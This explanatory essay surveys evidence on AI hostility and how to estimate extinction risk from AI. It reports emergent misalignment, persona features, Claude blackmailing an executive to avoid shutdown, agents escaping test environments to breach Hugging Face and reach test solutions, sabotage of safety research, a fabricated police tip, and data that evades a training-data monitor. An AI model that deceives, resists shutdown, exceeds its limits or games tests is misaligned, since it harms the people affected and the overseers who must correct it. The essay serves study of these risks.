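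Identifying an AI's needs is harder. A model trained to say it is content will probably say so, and one that has learned to imitate a resentful servant may complain about conditions that don't harm it. Even if people identified the needs correctly, they might not be willing to meet them. Factory farming continues even though many people accept that animals suffer, and Salib and Goldstein cite this as a reason not to rely on generosity. They prefer giving AIs rights that also benefit people.

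Better treatment works best with an AI whose wants are limited, since one with an open-ended goal would still gain from taking everything.

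## Have existing models shown hostility towards people?

Language models have threatened their users, blackmailed an executive in a test and recommended that AI enslave humanity. The circumstances often indicate whether a model had a goal of harming people, was playing a hostile character, or was pursuing some other task without regard for the people affected. These incidents can't show that a model feels hatred, because nobody knows whether models feel anything.

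### A reversed sign and an angry chatbot

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people liked, using a reward model trained on human ratings, when a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the accident.

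This resembles in form the negative weight that Sell and his co-authors find in hatred, because people's disapproval counted as a gain in training. But the model only learned to produce a certain kind of text, and could have done so without any notion of the people who disliked it. The accident is more worrying as an example of how a harmful goal could arise from a mistake in the code, without resentment or competition.

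Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, seemed much more hostile when it appeared in February 2023. It told a student who had published its confidential instructions, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." It threatened to blackmail a philosopher, then deleted the message. It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and limited each one to five exchanges.

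A character who takes everything personally, a common type in fiction, would explain both the chatbot's threats and its declarations of love. A settled wish to hurt people would explain only the threats. The chatbot could do little except search the web and write messages, so nobody learned whether it would have carried out a threat if it had been able to.

### From insecure code to enslaving humanity

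Researchers have studied one case of apparent hostility far more thoroughly than the others. Jan Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026. Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

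Nature Asia's *人工知能* ("Artificial intelligence"), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it responded that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice on other subjects.

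The researchers varied the training examples to find out what caused this. One of them describes the comparisons in a talk named after their term for the effect, *Emergent Misalignment*.

| Training examples | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Insecure code in reply to an ordinary request | About 20% |
| Secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, with a reason | Practically none |

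The effect disappeared when the user had a good reason to want insecure code, such as teaching a class on computer security, so learning to write such code was not enough to produce it. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it. Somebody who secretly puts flaws in a customer's program is probably malicious, but somebody who adds them at the customer's request is being helpful.

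The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" one, which had lost its safeguards against harmful requests. Unlike the jailbroken model, the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. This is odd for an AI with a final goal of harming people, since helping dangerous users would be an easy way to pursue that goal, but less odd for a model that has learned to play a nasty character in some situations and kept its old habits in others.

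In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's misalignment also varied from question to question. They could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity on each question before the fine-tuning. This suggests that the narrow training drew on tendencies the model already had.

### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for those tendencies inside GPT-4o. They began by showing that training on data other than code could also cause the effect. They trained versions of the model on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every version became broadly misaligned. When a user asked the version trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a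 Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

They then compared the model before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into recognisable concepts, or features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most powerful was most active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When they weakened it in the misaligned versions, malicious answers became much rarer. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

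OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model for giving bad answers, and the model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it should adopt a "bad boy" persona.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect easily. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with code. A deep-seated goal would presumably be harder to remove, so this is further evidence that the model was playing a role. But the researchers caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to fix. In this case, they knew what they were looking for, and the training that caused it had been brief.

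Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the misaligned character to its likely source, stories about villains and domination. In four models whose weights are public, they found similar features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding such stories.

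The effect can extend from answers to actions. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on the insecure-code study, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and became more broadly misaligned as a result. When researchers asked it to help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

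### What kind of character would write this?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, propose a general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to imitate a vast range of characters from its original training text, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

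A calculation with invented numbers shows how a few examples could have a large effect. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious. Suppose a malicious programmer would hide a flaw in half of all programs, while an honest one would leave such a flaw in one out of 100. The malicious programmer is then 50 times as likely to write a flawed program. After one such example, the odds that the Assistant is honest fall to about 2 to 1. After two, the odds are about 25 to 1 that it is malicious. But if the user asked for the flaw, both programmers would include it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest.

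Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. They don't think all training works as neatly as updating odds. Training also strengthens several explanations at once, since whoever wrote the bad code might be sarcastic or incompetent instead of malicious. That may be partly why the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only some of the time.

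The persona selection model also explains some hostility that seems to come from human writing about AI. When the researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Nothing in Claude's later training would reward an interest in paperclips. But the paperclip maximizer is one of the best-known characters in writing about AI, and the researchers' opening read like the start of a story about one.

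### Do stories about evil AI make AI evil?

If models learn to act like the villains they read about, people who write about dangerous AI may be helping to create it. The researcher Alex Turner named this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. It is plausible because models can learn a behaviour from descriptions of it. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it added certain notes to its code only when it was being tested. The model then began adding the notes when it could tell it was being tested.

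Anthropic suspects that something similar happened to Claude. In an experiment it published in 2025, Claude had access to an invented company's email and learned that an executive was about to shut Claude down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. This looks like strategic hostility, since Claude treated the executive as an obstacle to its survival. But Anthropic believes the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company also says newer models no longer behave this way. In *‘Maybe me too’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Elon Musk accepted some of the blame.

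Anthropic's explanation is an inference about one company's model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*, training four models from scratch on different text. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in dangerous situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

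The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, offering one aligned and one misaligned action for each. In one situation, an AI decides whether its successor should be loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the situations but not the other 1,503. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant.

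| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data made the models choose the misaligned action less often, so existing writing about AI seems to make them behave somewhat worse. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as stories about evil machines, so the comparison doesn't show how much those stories contributed.

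The extra documents about bad AIs had surprisingly little effect. The share of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51%, close to the 50% expected from a model choosing at random, and it didn't rise in situations that the documents didn't cover. The evidence that good examples teach restraint is much stronger. With documents about good AIs, the share fell to less than a quarter of what it had been, even in situations that the documents didn't cover. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it decides against it. A model that has never read about such choices may not know what is wrong with the harmful option.

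The benefit remained after the researchers trained all four models as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct bad behaviour more easily if the model already represents it clearly. But when they added the bad examples only at the end of the original training, the damage lasted.

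These were small models with 6.9 billion weights, far behind the leading ones, and they only had to choose between two written options. The options mostly concerned deception, power and survival, not a wish to hurt people. The good examples also failed to protect the models against emergent misalignment. Developers therefore have a reason to add stories about admirable AIs to their training text, but little reason to expect that leaving out text about dangerous AI would make models safe.

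Removing harmful text is also difficult, because it does not always look harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its training data. They instructed Claude to write data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

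### Damage without ill will

Models can also work against people for reasons other than hatred. In case studies from Anthropic, agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act for them. The company's examples of a model pursuing its own motives against a user's instructions include protecting another model and influencing an evaluation, neither of which requires a wish to hurt anybody.

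The same seems true of a more serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had been testing how good they were at cyberattacks, and they had gone beyond the test's closed environment.

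The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* records that the models reportedly accessed the solutions to the test. That suggests they were trying to get a good score, like a student who breaks into a teacher's office to read the exam paper but has nothing against the teacher. An AI that wanted to hurt Hugging Face or its customers could have destroyed data or published secrets. Pachocki notes that the models also followed a rule against manipulating people, though they ignored the spirit of other rules.

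Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own technical account, that before the incident the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Those signs were of models not staying within the limits of a task, so someone watching for anger or threats would not have noticed them.

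Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic published its assessment in September, calling the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models were only trying to solve the exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. They did not hide the evidence or work with other agents.

Anthropic tested whether the models acted this way only because they believed they were in a simulation. It edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but still took offensive actions. This is a better example of indifference than any of the threats are of hatred. The model may have given people's welfare some weight, but not enough to outweigh the exercise.

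A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on the websites of US government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access check, and got around limits on its web use. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

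A model can cause harm without having any interest in its victim. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model falsely wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The tip could have sent the police after an innocent person. But the model left the form's name and contact fields empty, and nothing in the account suggests that it wanted anybody arrested. It wrote the sort of thing that people write in such a form, apparently without considering that the police would read it.

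### Is there anything behind the character?

The hostility that models have shown so far seems to be learned from people. Bing's threats, the "bad boy" persona, the paperclips and the blackmail all have obvious precedents in human writing. This counts against the idea that a language model is an alien with a hatred of its own. If the persona selection model is right, dangerous behaviour will come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers could then look for these traits inside a model, because they know how the same traits appear in text about people.

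Marks and colleagues are not sure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has no aims and only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program. At the other extreme, the network is a shoggoth, an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users talking, even if no character aims to do so.

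One experiment hints that the Assistant's preferences influence more than its own lines. The researchers wrote the start of a message in which a *user* promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will get a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and if it lands tails, the Assistant will have to help poison a city's water. When the model finished the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the same model before its training as an assistant was typically close to even in tests of this kind. So something other than the Assistant was tilting the story in the Assistant's favour. The researchers don't think this settles which picture is right, and the preference is a decent one that most people would share.

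Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant will explain less of models' behaviour as developers train them more heavily on tasks. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human by playing only against themselves, and they pursue their goal without any human character. Language models start from human text, and reusing a character learned from that text is an easy way for them to learn an assistant's job. But heavier training by trial and error could make them rely on it less. This kind of training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their account predicted behaviour any worse. They consider it plausible that the account will keep predicting behaviour as well, and also plausible that it won't.

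The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Explaining them doesn't require a story about a villain, because training that rewards success at hard tasks could produce the same persistence by itself. A superintelligence that had moved far from human text might lose the kindness it learned from that text along with the grudges.

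## Does ignorance make the risk larger or smaller?

If today's models are a poor guide to a superintelligence, people have to decide whether to build one without knowing how it would behave. Some treat this ignorance as a reason to worry less, and others as a reason to worry more.

### Cowen and Alexander

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can predict AI's effects beyond the short term. He thinks AI is a change as large as the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody at the start of either had any real idea what would follow. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, including human extinction.

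Cowen also argues that the longer people reason about a future they can't see, the more they come to expect extinction. In his view, because it is easier to destroy than to create, it is also easier to describe the end of the world than to describe how a transformed world would work. He especially distrusts "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". Even if each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right given the steps before it, the whole argument has only a 39% chance.

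He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long calm that most living Americans have known is ending anyway. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm and to help with other threats to humanity, and he sees no benefit in waiting for China to take the lead. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports alignment research and has funded some.

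The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is concluding "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, but that wouldn't make it safe.

Alexander suggests that a better argument for Cowen's conclusion might be that humanity has never died out, so the estimated chance of extinction should start very low. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues explicitly that the base rate for human extinction is zero and that any estimate should start there. Alexander answers that the base rate depends on which cases we count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of 0%. But on about a dozen occasions a species of early human gave rise to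 a more intelligent one, and he says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests 100%. The zero is also weak evidence by itself, because no one could observe any other rate for the extinction of their own species.

We can't work out the chance of extinction by counting the other things that might happen. The aliens might want to study us, convert us or buy uranium, and somebody who listed 99 such endings besides extinction might put the chance of extinction at 1%. Adding another harmless ending to the list would lower that figure without making anybody safer.

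Alexander is right that uncertainty alone gives no reason for comfort. Cowen's case for going ahead also rests on the claims that the calm is ending, that the benefits will outweigh the harms and that rivals won't wait. But the claim about benefits is a long-range forecast, and someone who can't foresee the effects of AI can't know that the good ones will be larger.

Cowen's suspicion of long arguments applies best to a single detailed story. If a catastrophe could happen in any of ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Multiplying probabilities can therefore make catastrophe look unlikely if it needs many things to go wrong together, or likely if it needs only one of several.

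### Can anyone give a probability?

Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists other people's estimates. Yampolskiy's is 99.99%, Elon Musk's is around 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anybody who gives a number is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun gives no number, but thinks the danger is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may not all be estimating the same thing, because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of control.

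Surveys and tournaments at least put the same question to everyone in them:

| Who gave the estimates | Outcome by 2100 | Median | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | Near 0% to 1% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
| 59 people prominent in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 25% | 14% to 50% |

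Most people in the last group had already decided that the danger deserved their time, so its high median is not surprising. A question's wording can matter even more. In one study, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a good way to justify any of these numbers. There are no earlier cases to count, so this is uncertainty in Knight's sense. People have suggested using animal extinctions or the industrial revolution instead, but neither helps us estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

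A sound theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics to calculate what size of asteroid would cause a global catastrophe. Researchers have modeled when advanced AI might arrive, for instance by comparing computers with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these models don't address loss of control.

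A forecaster's past success is not a good reason to trust their estimates for very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another does the same but never gives a figure below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. On everyday questions the two would score almost the same. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better using one standard scoring method, and around a trillion using another.

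Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates, but in words such as "negligible" that readers interpret differently. They add that forecasts can be useful even for events that seem unique. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, and the invasion began on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts, but it gives little reason to trust forecasts of extinction. Unlike human extinction, wars have happened before, and forecasters learn within months whether they were right about them.

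A reader of the essay made a better objection, that uncertainty means the risk could be larger as well as smaller than estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, and they promise to argue for this elsewhere. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions. They discuss why forecasters might guess too high but set aside reasons they might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Someone else might place the burden on companies whose products could endanger everybody.

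Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that the risk is small. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to an optimistic blogger, notes that unpredictability is an argument against extreme confidence in either direction. Unpredictability counts against Yampolskiy's 99.99% as much as against a figure near zero, but it doesn't help us choose a number in between.

### Four safeguards

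It may be easier to estimate the risk in parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) do this in *AI Survival Stories*, which lists four ways humanity might survive over thousands of years:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* people ban the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
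- *Oversight:* some powerful AIs have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, the result is about 66%. If each has a 10% chance, it is one in 10,000. A ninefold difference in each safeguard's chance of failing therefore makes a 6,561-fold difference in the overall risk.

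Somebody who knows nothing about the safeguards might try to give each possibility equal weight, but there are several ways to do so:

| What gets equal weight | Chance that AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|
| Destruction and survival | 50% |
| The five end states (four kinds of survival, and destruction) | 20% |
| Success and failure of each safeguard, once the earlier ones have failed | 6.25% |

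The person knows the same things in all three rows. Treating the five end states as equally likely implies that the safeguards, in order, have an 80%, 75%, 67% and 50% chance of failing. It is odd for an ignorant person to believe that, but no odder than believing that humanity has a 93.75% chance of survival because someone has thought of four safeguards.

Alexander has the same problem when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. AI will either destroy humanity, rule over it, or do neither. Exactly one of these three statements will turn out to be true, so they can't each have a probability of 50%.

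Marco Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the most promising ways of overseeing a powerful AI may rely on other AIs, which would themselves have to be aligned. If alignment has failed, those methods are unavailable, so oversight has less than an even chance of working. Someone who was initially indifferent between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't would then give oversight a 75% chance of failing. This raises the overall risk from 6.25% to about 9.4%, an increase of half, without any new evidence about AI.

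There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If we treat them as a fifth safeguard with an even chance of failing, the risk falls to about 3.1%. If there are four of them, each with an even chance of failing, it falls to about 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible basis for either a single number or a range, and that any figure depends on an assumption about the unknown possibilities.

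Leonard Dung, another commentator on the paper, thinks we can still estimate a range for the risk. Anyone who lists ways to survive will miss some and so overestimate the risk. For example, they might not consider that many superhuman AIs could keep one another in check, even if none of them cared about people. (This is close to Cowen's worry that destruction is easier to describe than a world that keeps working.) But anyone who lists ways to be destroyed will also miss some, and so underestimate the risk. Dung therefore suggests using the first method for an upper limit and the second for a lower one. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

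In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper limit, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but probably won't. This comparison is too generous to their estimate, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has any experience of surviving a superintelligence. Dung's limits have a similar weakness, because they hold only if the probabilities of the listed stories are right, and those are guesses too.

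The model is more useful for testing whether a person's beliefs fit together. Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save humanity, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk below 5%, they must also believe that alignment or oversight would then have more than a 75% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such confidence is reasonable, given the difficulties each safeguard faces. Rory Svarc, defending the alignment story, questions whether their arguments are strong enough to rule it out. Their disagreement is about the safeguards themselves, so evidence about those could settle it.

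### Counting possible minds

Pessimists sometimes argue from ignorance as well. They say that friendly minds are a tiny fraction of all possible minds, so a superintelligence will almost certainly be unfriendly. Like listing 99 harmless reasons for an alien visit, this argument judges how likely an outcome is by counting possibilities, but here most of the possibilities are bad.

The share of possible minds that would be friendly to humans depends on how we group them. If we count every possible final goal separately, hardly any involve human welfare. If we sort minds by whether they would protect people, ignore them or attack them, and give each group equal weight, a third are friendly. Not knowing what a superintelligence would want gives us no reason to prefer either way of counting.

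AI systems also "do not form goals at random", as Cappelen and colleagues write, though they see this as a reason for concern. Companies want AI workers that put their employers' interests ahead of other people's, and Cappelen and colleagues expect such workers to come into conflict with some humans.

The odds of getting a friendly mind depend heavily on how well training selects for one. Suppose only one possible mind in a million is friendly, and training always accepts a friendly mind. If training accepts only one unfriendly mind in ten million, the odds are about ten to one that an accepted mind is friendly. If it accepts one unfriendly mind in ten, the odds are about 100,000 to one that an accepted mind is unfriendly. The rarity of friendly minds therefore matters only if training is bad at telling the two kinds apart. It could be, since an unfriendly AI might behave well on purpose,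 but that claim needs evidence about training.

Gallow's work on instrumental convergence supports the same conclusion. When he assumed total ignorance about an AI's desires, he found only weak biases towards dangerous behaviour. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some of the traditional arguments for risk may fail under that assumption. They suggest strengthening the arguments by assuming more about an AI's circumstances, for example that people keep replacing it, taking the products of its labour and frustrating its goals. These assumptions may or may not describe the future well, but they replace an argument from ignorance with claims that people can check.

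### Choosing without a probability

People still have to choose, and they can use several rules to do so without knowing the odds. Suppose building a superintelligence now would be worth 100 if it went well and −10,000 if it destroyed humanity, while not building it would be worth 0.

The usual rule is to maximize expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, building makes sense only if the chance of destruction is below about 1%. At 0.38%, the median for forecasters in the 2022 tournament, building has an expected value of 62. At 3%, the median for AI experts, it has an expected value of −203. Whether the rule favors building therefore depends on which group's guess we use.

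The answer also depends on how bad extinction would be. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that everyone should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

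A second rule is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Here that means not building, since the worst outcome is 0 without building and −10,000 with it. But the rule would forbid building even if the chance of destruction were one in a trillion, and anyone who followed it in daily life would never cross a road. It also can't settle the choice if both options could end in extinction. If humanity might die out from a plague that a superintelligence would have prevented, as Cowen's remark about other threats suggests, not building has the same worst outcome as building.

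The precautionary principle is less strict. It rules out an option only if a very serious harm is likely enough. Kate Vredenburgh describes a flaw in it in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Suppose the threshold is 1%, and companies release 100 models in a row, each adding a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. No single release reaches the threshold, so the principle permits each one, but the whole series carries a risk of about 9.5%, which the principle forbids. It does not specify whether a government should judge each release or the series. Vredenburgh expects politicians to look at one step at a time, as they have with climate change.

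Cappelen and colleagues reply that a government applying the principle properly would consider how each release makes the next more likely. At some point the accumulated risk would cross the threshold, and the principle would then require a ban. They admit that it may be hard to tell in practice when that has happened. If nobody can know the probability, the government can't use a threshold stated as a probability and needs one based on something it can measure.

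A fourth approach is to use a range of probabilities. With a range of 0.38% to 12%, building is worth between 62 and −1,112. Someone following a cautious rule would compare the lowest value of each option and decide not to build. Someone following a permissive rule would reject an option only if it did worse than another at every probability in the range, so they would allow either choice. The ends of the range are as hard to justify as a single number, and Grossi doubts that anyone can give them. If the range widens to cover 0% to 100%, the cautious rule becomes the worst-case rule, and the permissive rule still allows both options.

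### Research first, or limits first

A third option in the example is to find out whether the superintelligence would be safe and build it only if it would. This gives the 100 if the AI is safe and 0 if it isn't. Whatever the probability of destruction, that is at least as good as building now or never building, provided that the research is reliable and costs little. So if the risk is unknown but knowable, people can agree to do the research without first agreeing on the probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent investigation and precautions.

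If the risk is unknowable, waiting for research to give a reliable answer would mean either waiting forever or giving up and building anyway. A sensible policy therefore has to work even if no one knows what the AI is disposed to do. Whether an AI is friendly or hostile, governments could limit how capable it may become or what it can control, and they could require that people always be able to switch it off. METR's reviewers used similar reasoning when they judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

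People lose the most from limits on AI that turn out to have been unnecessary, since they would give up the benefits of an AI that was safe all along. Limits are also hard to enforce across borders. Cappelen and colleagues note that a ban in Europe alone would plausibly have little effect on the total danger, because the United States and China would continue developing AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One example would be protecting power grids better against cyberattack, which also stops human criminals. The reader who objected to their confidence asked that such policies also help if the risk is high. That test is harder to meet, and a protected power grid might not do much to stop a superintelligence.

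Temporary limits can also make research more useful, because more time can turn a question that is unknowable in practice into one that is merely unknown. But Grossi describes how a delay could backfire. In this scenario, governments ban the research after an alarming accident, and funding disappears, even for work on control. AI becomes extremely powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people have only outdated methods for overseeing it. To avoid this, a ban on building more powerful AI would have to allow research on existing AI, and that research would still need funding.
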